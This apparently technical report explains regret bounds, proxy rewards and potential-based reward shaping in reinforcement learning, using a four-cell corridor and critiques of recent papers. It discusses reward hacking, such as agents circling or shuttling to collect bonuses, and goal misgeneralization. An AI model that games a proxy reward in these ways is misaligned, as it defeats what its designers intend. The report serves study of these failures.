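# Regret bounds and reward shaping in reinforcement learning, and what they say about the values a trained system learns

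## Reward, optimal policies and the two meanings of regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games, robots that walk and, more recently, language models. Its theory includes two well-developed sets of results about reward. Shaping theorems give the conditions under which changing a reward leaves the best behaviour the same. Regret bounds are limits on how much reward an agent loses, either while it is still learning or because it learned from the wrong reward.

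Both bear on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. A designer who trains a system with reward would like to know what goals it will have afterwards, including in situations that training never covered. How much theorems about reward can help answer this depends on their assumptions, several of which are part of the basic definitions.

### A corridor with four cells

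The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

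Suppose a corridor has four cells, s0, s1, s2 and the goal. The agent starts at s0 and can step left or right. A step left from s0 hits a wall and leaves the agent in s0. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ (counting from zero). An agent that walks straight to the goal receives 0, then 0, then 1, so its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The expected return J(π) of a policy π is its average return over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The corridor has eight policies that involve no chance. One goes right in every cell and scores 0.81. The other seven turn back at some cell and never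 reach the goal, so they score 0. A policy that flips a fair coin at every step eventually reaches the goal and has an expected return of about 0.43.

The optimal policy set contains every policy with the highest expected return; here its only member is "always right". The policy ordering ranks all policies by expected return, so it contains more information than the optimal set. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, illustrate the difference with a textbook grid that has a goal cell and a fire cell. If the task is defined only by the optimal policy, walking into the fire and idling at the start are equally wrong, though any designer would prefer idling.

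The value function V gives the expected return from each state onwards. For the straight walker it is 0.81 at s0, 0.9 at s1 and 1 at s2. The Q-function gives the expected return after taking a particular action first. At s2, it is 0.81 for stepping left and then behaving optimally, and 1 for stepping right.

Later arguments use a policy's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. For the straight walker, this is 1 for "right at s0", 0.9 for "right at s1", 0.81 for "right at s2", and zero for everything else. Karwowski and colleagues point out that a policy's expected return is the sum of the entries in its occupancy measure, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Any reward for something the policy never does is therefore multiplied by zero and does not affect the return.

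### Loss while learning, and loss from the wrong reward

The word "regret" has two meanings in this literature, and readers can mistake a bound on one kind for a bound on the other.

Cumulative regret is the reward an agent loses over its whole learning run by not acting optimally from the start. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, stress that they measure performance during learning, whereas much earlier work judged the final policy. They do not discount rewards, and they define regret after T steps as Tρ* minus the reward collected so far, where ρ* is the best achievable average reward per step. Suppose the agent in the corridor returns to s0 whenever it reaches the goal. The best policy then earns a reward of 1 every three steps, so an agent that has collected 20 after 90 steps has a regret of 30 − 20 = 10.

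With discounting the definition becomes awkward. Jaksch and colleagues note that adding up regret over the states an agent visits counts a late loss as heavily as an early one, which is roughly what discounting was supposed to prevent. Working run by run avoids the trouble. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, sum over K runs, or episodes:

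Regret(K) = Σₖ [V*(s) − V^πₖ(s)]

Here s is the starting state of run k, V* is the optimal value function and πₖ is the policy the agent used in that run. Their episodes have a fixed length and no discount, but the same sum works for discounted runs of the corridor. An agent that spends its first ten runs pushing against the wall and then walks straight in every later run has a cumulative regret of 10 × 0.81 = 8.1. All of that regret comes from the first ten runs, and the agent's final policy is optimal.

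Regret under the true reward involves both the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward, which is used in training. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) take two policies, π₁ and π₂, where π₂ scores at least as well as π₁ on the proxy. The regret of moving from π₁ to π₂ is then J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), where J₁ is the expected return under the true reward. They compare this regret with the range of J₁, from the worst policy to the best, because multiplying the true reward by ten would otherwise multiply the regret by ten without changing how policies rank.

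Suppose the designer of the corridor decides to encourage progress and pays an extra 0.5 every time the agent enters s1.

| Policy | Return under the true reward | Return under the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| Flip a coin at every step | 0.43 | 1.49 |
| Step back and forth between s0 and s1 | 0 | 2.63 |
| Push against the wall | 0 | 0 |

The best policy under the proxy moves back and forth between s0 and s1 forever. Its regret under the true reward is 0.81 − 0 = 0.81, the entire range of possible true returns. Even partial optimisation of the proxy can do harm here, because switching from the straight walk to the coin flips raises the proxy return but lowers the true return by 0.38.

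The size of the bonus matters a great deal. With a bonus of 0.1 the straight walk earns 0.91 on the proxy and the shuttle only 0.53, so the optimal policy stays where it was and optimising the wrong reward costs nothing. The switch comes at 0.19. (Shaping theorems pick out a class of bonuses for which no such threshold exists.)

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) contains a larger example of the same construction. The experimenters took a policy from the bottom quarter of true returns, found the three transitions it made most often, and added a bonus to those transitions large enough to move the proxy's optimal policy into that bottom quarter. They built three proxies this way, whose optimal policies fell at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. Because they designed these proxies to mislead, the results show that a bonus on three transitions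 can do this much damage, but not how often designers make such a mistake.

An agent can have low regret in one sense and high regret in the other. If it found the shuttle on its first run, it would have no cumulative regret under the proxy it was learning from, but the maximum regret under the true reward. Zhang and colleagues note that a bound on cumulative regret also yields a guarantee about the learned policy, since a policy picked at random from a long run with low regret is probably close to optimal. That guarantee applies to the reward the agent received, which may be a proxy.

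### Value functions and learned values

The word "value" is also ambiguous. The value function is a table of expected returns. In the corridor it assigns 1 to s2, a cell that gives no reward, because s2 is one step from the goal. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, uses chess to explain the difference between reward and value as one between ends and means. Winning gets a reward of 1, losing −1 and every other position 0. A player still guards the queen because keeping it helps to win, and the value function records that sort of usefulness.

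In this report, "learned values" means the dispositions that steer a trained system's choices, including in situations unlike its training. These are properties of the system and differ from a value function, which is determined by a policy, a reward and an environment.

The corridor shows that behaviour in training does not settle them. Suppose a flag hangs over the goal, and its position is part of the state. During training the flag is always at the right-hand end. One system learns to walk towards the flag and another learns to walk right. Both score 0.81 on every run, and no amount of observation in the training corridor will tell them apart. If the corridor is then mirrored, so that the agent starts at the right-hand end and the flag hangs at the left, the system that follows the flag scores 0.81 again. The system that walks right pushes against a wall and scores 0. Alignment researchers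 call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. The system can still walk, but it pursues something that coincided with the intended goal only during training.

The MDP formalism allows this. States with the flag on the left have zero occupancy in training, and Karwowski and colleagues observe that changing what a policy does in states it never visits leaves its occupancy measure unchanged. Its expected return then stays the same too, whatever the reward. Abel and colleagues note that if two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, a designer cannot find a Markov reward that gives one a higher return from the start than the other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) goes further and adopts the principle that policies which produce identical histories are equally good. Skalse and colleagues assume that every state is reachable and remark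 that one can delete any that are not. This does no harm to their theorems, but it removes the states with the flag on the left, which are the ones that matter to someone worried about the right-walker.

A stricter definition of optimality would help a little. It requires a policy to be best from every state, visited or not, and a finite MDP always has such a policy. If the reward is for reaching the flag wherever it hangs, the right-walker doesn't meet this definition. But training in the original corridor never tests whether a policy meets it, so training doesn't push the system toward one that does.

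### The reward as the definition of the task

Most of the theory assumes that the reward defines the task and that the optimal policy is the solution. The first assumption is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

Bowling and colleagues worked out when this is true. They begin with preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. Four of their conditions are the classical axioms of expected utility. The preferences must cover every pair of options, and if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A must be preferred to C. Mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change which is preferred. For any outcome between a good one and a bad one, some gamble between the good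 and the bad must be equally attractive. The fifth condition is new. It requires that putting the same step in front of two histories scales the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. In the corridor the factor is 0.9. Preferences correspond to a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, exactly when they satisfy all five conditions.

An ordinary goal such as "go as fast as possible while keeping risk under a fixed limit" can violate the mixing condition and the gamble condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that encoding a goal as reward rules out the possibility that two outcomes are incomparable. Abel and colleagues found that, on a grid where the state is just the agent's position, no Markov reward ranks the four policies that satisfy "always move in the same direction" above all others.

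At the other extreme, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is a single deterministic policy, a reward of +1 for each action that policy would take and −1 for any other will always express it. In the corridor, that means giving +1 for every step right. This reward does not involve the goal at all, yet it has the same optimal policy as the original, so the optimal policy alone cannot distinguish the two. The difference may matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the trained system will follow the flag.

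All of this concerns what a designer can write down. Abel and colleagues picture a designer, Alice, who conveys a task to a learner, Bob. They assume that Bob maximises reward, and they explicitly set aside how the reward shapes his learning along the way. Questions about learned values fall mostly within what they set aside.

Alignment researchers nevertheless adopted the framework because it represents human intentions as the true reward and gives a definite account of how things go wrong. Van Roy traces the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers can use reward to state that warning mathematically. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, models the true reward as a random quantity unknown to the agent and too complex to codify,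 and has the agent optimise an approximation. Regret under the true reward then measures the harm.

This drops the assumption that the training reward defines the task, since a proxy can be wrong, but keeps the assumption that the trained system will behave like the optimal policy for whatever reward it received. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has argued that the second assumption is the one to abandon and that the optimal policy is the wrong thing to study.

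We can therefore ask three questions about any theorem or experiment on reward: what it assumes about the environment and how well the agent optimises; what exactly it preserves or bounds (the optimal policy set, the whole policy ordering, or one of the two regrets); and what follows for learned values. For the harmless bonus of 0.1 for entering s1, the calculation assumes γ = 0.9 and an agent that reaches the optimum. The bonus preserves the optimal policy but not the ordering, because the shuttle now beats pushing against the wall, whereas the two used to tie. The calculation doesn't show whether a system trained with the bonus has also learned to value entering s1, which might become visible only after the flag has moved.

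## Extra rewards that leave the best policies unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Because the agent had to learn both skills at once, they added a reward for driving towards the goal, but no penalty for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles of radius 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They explained that "[s]uch behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent earned the bonus on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

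Engineers call this kind of help reward shaping, an idea that comes from psychology. According to the online notes *Reward Shaping*, B. F. Skinner proposed it in 1938 as a way to teach animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simple steps.

The four-cell corridor has the same flaw if its designer adds a reward of 0.5 for every step to the right. The straight walk to the goal then earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5, or about 2.17. Pacing between s0 and s1 earns 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, the same as when only entering s1 was rewarded. Walking to s2 and then pacing between s1 and s2 earns even more, about 2.87.

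Here too, a bonus below about 0.27 does no harm. But the designer has to solve the corridor to find that threshold, and a designer who can already solve the task has little need for the bonus.

### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a class of bonuses that needs no such calculation. The designer picks a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. For a step from s to s', the agent then receives the ordinary reward R plus

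F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The theorem is that a policy is optimal under R + F if and only if it is optimal under R. It holds for any potential, including one that rates the worst states highest.

Take Φ = 0, 0.5, 1 and 0 for s0, s1, s2 and the goal. A step from s0 to s1 now earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the step back loses 0.5. Discounted by one step, that loss is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the round trip earns nothing. The step from s1 to s2 earns 0.4. The last step earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 in potential, for a total of 0. The whole walk is therefore worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.81.

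| Policy | True return | With 0.5 per step right | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.81 | 2.17 | 0.81 |
| Flip a coin at every step | 0.43 | 1.96 | 0.43 |
| Pace between s0 and s1 | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |
| Walk to s2, then pace between s1 and s2 | 0 | 2.87 | 0 |
| Push against the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To prove this in general, add up the extra rewards along a run that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

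Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle of the run is added when the agent arrives at a state and subtracted when it leaves, so the sum telescopes. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent did.

The same sum works from any state s onwards. Whichever action the agent takes at s, and whichever policy π it follows afterwards, its extra rewards from that point add up to −Φ(s). So

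Q'^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q' is the Q-function under the shaped reward. The term Φ(s) does not depend on the action. Subtracting it lowers all the actions at s by the same amount, and the best one remains the best. At s2 in the corridor, stepping left was worth 0.81 and stepping right 1. With Φ(s2) = 1 they are worth −0.19 and 0, and the gap of 0.19 is unchanged.

In his slides Klassen reaches the identity by another route, through the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal Q-function by how it relates one step to the next:

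Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s', a')]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the brackets. The right-hand side becomes

E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and Q* − Φ satisfies it. With a discount below 1 and bounded rewards, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q* − Φ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped problem.

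The identity holds for every policy, not just optimal ones. As Klassen remarks, a nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal, and the ranking of all policies from a fixed starting state doesn't change.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects a common misstatement about such loops. Individual steps around a cycle may earn positive extra rewards, as the step from s0 to s1 does, but the agent cannot raise its total by going round again.

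Ng and colleagues also gave methods for constructing potentials from the distance to the goal or from subgoals. The ideal potential would be the optimal value function, which in the corridor is Φ = 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0. Every step right then earns exactly zero, and a step left immediately earns −0.081 at s0, −0.171 at s1 and −0.19 at s2, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would still find the goal. A designer rarely knows the optimal value function, so in practice the potential is a guess at it, and the quality of the guess affects how fast the agent learns.

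### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

Half of the theorem is older than the 1999 paper. *Reward Shaping* credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975, which he called the transformation method. Porteus also described changes to an environment's transitions that preserve the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues added a partial converse and used the theorem to explain well-known failures of shaping.

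Conversely, Ng and colleagues showed that any additive bonus without the potential-based form leads to the wrong policy under some choice of transitions and true rewards. A designer who knows nothing more about the environment therefore cannot rely on such a bonus, though it may do no harm in a particular environment. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes which policies are best.

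Suppose first that the bonus for getting from x to y is larger for one action than for another. We can build an environment in which both actions lead from x to y, and the true reward is higher for the action with the smaller bonus by half the difference between the bonuses. An agent that maximises the sum of the true reward and the bonus then picks the wrong action.

Now suppose that the bonus depends only on the two states, and let runs end in a state e. Let Φ(e) = 0 and Φ(x) = −F(x, e) for every other state x. If F(x, y) = γΦ(y) − Φ(x) for every pair of states, then F is potential-based. If the equation fails for some pair, we can build an environment with two routes from x to the end. The direct route collects a bonus of F(x, e), and the route through y collects F(x, y) + γF(y, e). These amounts differ because they are equal exactly when the equation holds. If the true reward again favours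 the route with the smaller bonus by half the difference, the agent takes the other route.

This argument works only if we are free to invent environments. According to the notes in *Reward Shaping*, the 1999 converse assumes that the transitions are "complete", and Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse in 2022 under weaker assumptions. In a single known environment, other bonuses can also be safe. For example, a bonus of 0.1 per step to the right is not potential-based, but it does no harm in the corridor. If the reward at the goal were 0.3 instead of 1, however, the threshold would fall from about 0.27 to 0.08, and the same bonus would make the agent pace back and forth. A designer who doesn't know such numbers can still safely use a potential-based bonus. Bahrpeyma describes the converse similarly and notes that researchers have since found wider classes of safe bonuses by assuming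 more about the bonus itself, mainly to make curiosity rewards safe.

### Endings, infinite worlds and changing potentials

The proof relied on the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinking to zero, but many training runs stop long before that. If a run ends after N steps in state s_N, the extra rewards add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, observes that the first term depends on the agent's actions, since they determine where and when the run ends.

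His counterexample has two exits next to each other. The first gives a true reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, moving from a neighbouring state with potential 0 to the first exit earns 1000γ, and moving to the second earns 100 + 10γ. With γ = 0.9 that is 900 against 109, so the agent takes the exit with no true reward. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step. He shows that this fails, because the states just before the exits can have the same difference in potential. The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, whether it reaches a goal or hits a time limit.

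This condition is easy to forget because the simplest tasks can still work when it is broken. Suppose the potential in the corridor keeps rising, to 1.5 at the goal. The straight walk then earns 0.81 + 0.729 × 1.5, or about 1.90. Because the goal is the only source of true reward and the only place a run ends, the leftover term is proportional to the true return for every policy, and the ranking does not change. But if the potential at the goal is −2, the straight walk earns 0.81 − 1.46 = −0.65 while pacing still earns 0, so the agent learns to stay away from the goal.

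Without discounting (γ = 1), the conditions are stricter. In Klassen's statement of the theorem, every policy must eventually reach a final state from which no more reward can come, and that state must have a potential of zero.

A potential also has to stay within fixed limits if the environment has infinitely many states. For example, a corridor might run forever to the right, with cells numbered from 0, a discount factor of 0.9 and the potential Φ(n) = (1/0.9)ⁿ. Every step to the right earns an extra reward of zero, because the potential grows as fast as the discount shrinks it. An agent that stays in cell 0 loses 0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1. Moving right forever therefore beats staying in cell 0 by 1, although the true reward did not distinguish them. This cannot happen in a finite environment, but a neural network that rates camera images has no built-in limit on its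 output.

Nor does the original theorem cover a potential that changes while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012, and Bahrpeyma gives the form of the bonus:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s)

The designer evaluates the old state's potential at departure and the new state's potential at arrival, so the sum telescopes as before. If the designer gets this pairing wrong, the agent can gain net reward by going in a loop. Say the agent enters s1 while Φ(s1) = 0.5 and earns 0.45. The designer then lowers Φ(s1) to 0.25, and the agent steps back to s0 and loses 0.25, or 0.225 after discounting, for a net gain of 0.225. With the correct pairing, the agent would have earned only 0.225 on entering, and its net gain would have been zero.

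The extension has a limit that matters for modern systems. Bahrpeyma argues that if the potential depends on the learner's estimates or stored experience, the guarantee applies only to a much larger problem whose states include those quantities. Bahrpeyma warns against claiming that the guarantee also holds for the original environment.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers now ask language models for the kind of guidance that Randløv and Alstrøm wrote by hand, and several papers from 2026 use the 1999 theorem to argue that this guidance leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The theorem applies only to rewards added to an existing reward. In Bahrpeyma's classification, a reward model trained on human preferences usually replaces the task reward, so there is no original reward whose optimal policies it could preserve.

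*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests reward functions that language models wrote as code for small grid worlds. In one of these worlds, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward move, and the agent learned to walk in circles, much like the bicycle agent from 1998. It reached the goal in only about 5% of runs.

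Wang and colleagues state that their rewards aren't guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, because the generated code need not be potential-based. They add that a one-time bonus prevents the agent from collecting it endlessly but can still change which route the agent prefers. This happens in the corridor if the agent receives 0.1 the first time it bumps into the left-hand wall. Bumping into the wall and then walking to the goal gives a return of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.829, slightly more than the 0.81 for walking straight there.

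A reward without a guarantee can still be useful, but it can also do harm. On the task with the key and the door, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 58.3% with the model's first attempt, and to 97.6% when the model could revise its code after short trial runs. On a task with a gap in a wall of lava, the first attempt lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%. Wang and colleagues looked for circling by checking for high reward with low success, which requires a separate measure of success. The check also raises false alarms. On one task, success rose from 71% to 100% when they removed the check, though with only three runs per setting.

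Müller and Kudenko (2026) apply the theorem in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They show a small vision-language model two images of a simulated robot arm, ask which is closer to the goal, and train a network to predict the answers. They use this network as the potential and compare the results with those of an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, which uses such a network as the reward. In both cases they add the task's own sparse reward. The network improved on the sparse reward alone in all five tasks of their main comparison when used as a potential, but when used as a reward it hindered learning on three of them, and the agent could settle on inferior policies.

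In a further test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a labeller whose accuracy they could set. Even when every label was wrong, so that the potential pointed away from the goal, the agent still learned to open a door. The theorem predicts that opening the door remains optimal, but it doesn't predict that the agent will learn to do so. That was an empirical finding, which they attribute to the exploration built into their learning algorithm.

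They also attend to the conditions by setting the potential to zero at terminal states and keeping the network's output between 0 and 0.9. Since the reward at the goal is 1, the final step keeps a positive reward, unlike the last step in the corridor, where the agent's net reward is zero. They rely on Devlin and Kudenko to justify changing the potential during training, but their own algorithm follows a different procedure, recalculating the extra rewards of all stored experience with the newest potential. According to Bahrpeyma's analysis, this gives the learner a series of problems, each with a fixed potential. The 1999 theorem covers each problem separately, so the conclusion about optimal policies still holds, though not for the reason they cite.

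In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model to list subgoals as well as to rate the agent's progress towards the current one between 0 and 1. This rating serves as the potential. They claim that the ratings can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the set of optimal policies. By contrast, they rightly say that the theorem does not cover Eureka and Text2Reward, two systems in which a language model writes reward code.

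However, the terms in their own formula don't cancel when the subgoal changes. For a step from s to s' under subgoal g, the agent receives γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g). If it completes g at s' and moves on to a new subgoal h, the next step subtracts Φ(s', h) instead of Φ(s', g), which leaves an extra γ[Φ(s', g) − Φ(s', h)] in the total reward. If the model rates a finished subgoal 1 and a new one 0.2, the agent gains 0.8 for finishing, before discounting. This is in effect an ordinary bonus for completing subgoals, and it depends on which subgoals the agent completes and when. The fix is to use γΦ(s', h) in place of γΦ(s', g) on the step that completes g, as the theorem requires if the subgoal is part of the state.

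Hounwanou and colleagues also checked their claim numerically on a three-state problem and found the same optimal policy under four potentials. For the potential equal to 1 everywhere, they report a shaped value of 0.71 for the best policy, which is possible only if the final state also had a potential of 1. With zero there, the value would be −0.1. The check still passed because the leftover term happened to favour the correct policy. With a potential of −3 everywhere, including the final state, waiting at the start would have been worth 2 and the correct route only 1.47. They switched shaping off in their training runs to save computing time, so those runs add no evidence for the claim.

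*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) likewise uses an estimate of progress as the potential, for tasks that give a single reward for success, and repeats the 1999 proof. Its theorem, as printed, sets no condition on the potential at the end of a run. Progress is highest at success, where the potential should be zero. If runs can end in only one way, this is as harmless as the 1.5 at the end of the corridor. If runs also stop at a time limit, an agent could gain by being nearly finished when time runs out.

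*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) stretches the theorem furthest, applying it to a language model that solves problems in writing. A second model scores the quality of the reasoning, and that score is the potential. The question alone scores zero, so the extra rewards over a whole answer add up to its final score. The paper presents this as potential-based shaping and concludes that the optimal policy does not change.

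But the score of the finished answer is the leftover term that Grześ warned about, and it depends on what the model wrote. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the reasoning score adds at most 0.5. Correct answers still earn more than incorrect ones, but if two correct answers have different reasoning scores, they no longer tie and only the higher-scoring one can remain optimal. With a larger bonus, a wrong answer with a high reasoning score could earn more than a correct one. If the final potential were zero, as the theorem requires, the extra rewards for every answer would sum to zero. GRPO, the training method in the paper, uses the total for a whole answer, so the bonus can affect training only by violating the condition that guarantees the best policies stay unchanged.

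### What a designer can conclude

A designer can use the theorem to test whether a bonus changes the task. The bonus passes if it can be written as a difference of potentials, and the potential is bounded and equals zero wherever a run can end. If the potential changes over time, the designer also needs to check the pairing. Without discounting, a quick check is to add up the bonus around a loop. If the total isn't zero, the bonus can't be a difference of potentials. The forward bonus fails this check because a step right followed by a step left gives a total of 0.5.

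Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies under the original reward, so if that reward is a flawed proxy, shaping preserves the flaw. For example, if an agent in a corridor receives a reward of 0.5 for entering s1, it will still prefer to shuttle back and forth whatever potential the designer adds, and its regret under the true reward stays at 0.81.

The theorem also doesn't determine which policy an agent will have when training stops. For a suboptimal policy, the identity Q' = Q − Φ shows only that its shortfall is the same under both rewards. Müller and Kudenko found slower and less reliable convergence on the more complex kitchen tasks than on the simpler ones, even though their bonus had the same theoretical backing in both.

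When several policies are optimal, the theorem guarantees that they all stay optimal, but it doesn't determine which one the agent learns. In the training corridor, walking towards the flag and walking right are both optimal. A designer might base the potential on the distance to the flag or on the distance to the right-hand end. The flag always hangs at that end during training, so the two potentials produce identical rewards at every step. Both pass the test, and neither gives the agent any reason to learn one habit over the other.

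## Regret bounds for learning by trial, and what they assume

The shaping theorem compares finished policies, but it doesn't address how an agent that knows nothing about its environment finds a good policy, or how much reward it loses along the way. A bound on cumulative regret is an upper limit on that loss, and its most important feature is how it grows with the number of steps T. An agent that never improves loses about the same amount at every step, so its regret is linear in T. If regret grows more slowly, for example like √T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Theorists then call the algorithm "no-regret", although its total regret may be large.

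*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) explains why two obvious ways of learning don't achieve this reliably. An agent that estimates the environment and follows the best policy for its estimates can settle too early on a mediocre policy and never collect the data that would correct it. Mixing in random actions keeps the data coming, but the agent may then take exponentially long to learn. Suppose a corridor has 20 cells and any wrong step sends the agent back to the start. An agent that flips a coin at every step needs about two million steps, on average, to get through once, while one that methodically tries each action once in each cell needs a few hundred.

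### Optimism in UCRL2

Jaksch and colleagues built their algorithm, UCRL2, on the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. UCRL2 requires the number of states S and the number of actions A as inputs, and it assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent learns in one continuous run, without resets.

The agent first counts how often it has taken each action in each state, what reward it received on average and where it ended up. It then considers every MDP that these data don't rule out. Suppose it has tried an action N times in some state by step t. A plausible model may place the mean reward of that action at most

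√(7 log(2SAt/δ) / 2N)

away from the observed average. Its transition probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by at most

√(14 S log(2At/δ) / N)

when we add up the differences over all possible next states. Here δ is the probability of failure that the designer accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true environment stays inside the set throughout the run.

These sets are very wide at first. With 10 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.1, the second width is still about 1.45 after 1,000 tries of every action in every state, when the most any two probability distributions can differ is 2. After a million tries of each, the width is about 0.06.

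The agent picks the most favourable model from this set and plans for it, using a method Jaksch and colleagues call extended value iteration. The method repeatedly computes how good each state is, each time giving every action the highest plausible reward and shifting as much probability as the set allows from the worst next states to the best one.

The agent follows the resulting policy until the total number of times it has taken some action in some state doubles. Then it updates the set and plans again. This doubling rule makes replanning rare. With 10 states and 4 actions, the agent replans at most about 1,200 times in 5 billion steps.

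Optimism limits regret because, if the true environment is in the set, the most favourable model predicts at least as much average reward as the true optimum, apart from a small planning error. The agent's regret during a phase is therefore at most the difference between the reward this model predicts and the reward the agent receives. If there is no difference, the agent is already earning the optimal reward. If there is one, the model was wrong about an action the agent took, and taking that action added data that narrow the set at that point. The agent may stay badly wrong about actions it never takes, but it chose its current policy even when it judged those actions by the most favourable model in the set.

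The size of the bound follows from adding up these mistakes. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the model's transition probabilities for an action tried N times are off by about √(S/N). Each unit of misplaced probability costs at most D, a property of the environment explained below, so the next try costs at most about D√(S/N). Over N tries, the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N comes to about 2√N. There are SA combinations of state and action, and the tries add up to T. The sum of the √N terms is largest when the agent spreads its tries evenly, which makes it SA × √(T/SA) = √(SAT). Multiplying by D√S gives DS√(AT). With constants and logarithm restored, the theorem puts the regret of UCRL2, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every T above 1, at no more than

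34 · DS √(AT log(T/δ)).

### The diameter

The diameter D of the environment is the largest average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each trip. In the four-cell corridor, with the agent returned to s0 whenever it reaches the goal, the longest trip is from s0 to s2, so D = 2.

Jaksch and colleagues introduced the diameter, D, because it measures how much reward an agent can lose through a mistake. An agent that ends up in a bad region can get back to a good one in about D steps, and it loses at most 1 in reward per step on the way. The values of any two states therefore differ by at most D, so each unit of misplaced probability adds at most D to the loss.

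Jaksch and colleagues also proved that every algorithm must incur some regret of this kind. Their construction starts with two states, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. In the zero-reward state, every action leads to the other state with probability 4/D, except one action whose probability is very slightly higher. In the state with reward 1, every action leads back with probability 4/D. They join about S/2 copies of this pair into one environment, and only one copy contains the better action, so an agent has to try many actions many times to find it. They chose the better action's advantage based on T, so that it is big enough to matter over the whole run but too small to detect quickly. The expected regret of any algorithm in the worst such environment is at least 0.015·√(DSAT), provided that S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 log_A S, and T is at least DSA.

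The upper and lower bounds both grow like √T. Apart from constants and a logarithm, they differ by a factor of √(DS). Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right powers of D and S.

### How many steps before the bound is informative

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret after T steps can never exceed T. A bound larger than T is therefore empty. With 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 20, the upper bound is

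34 × 20 × 10 × √(4T log(T/δ)) = 13,600 × √(T log(T/δ)).

This bound falls below T once T exceeds about 185 million times log(T/δ), which takes 4.5 billion steps for δ = 0.1 and 5 billion for δ = 0.01. Even then the theorem guarantees almost nothing. It guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 per step only after about 540 billion steps, even though the environment has just 40 combinations of state and action.

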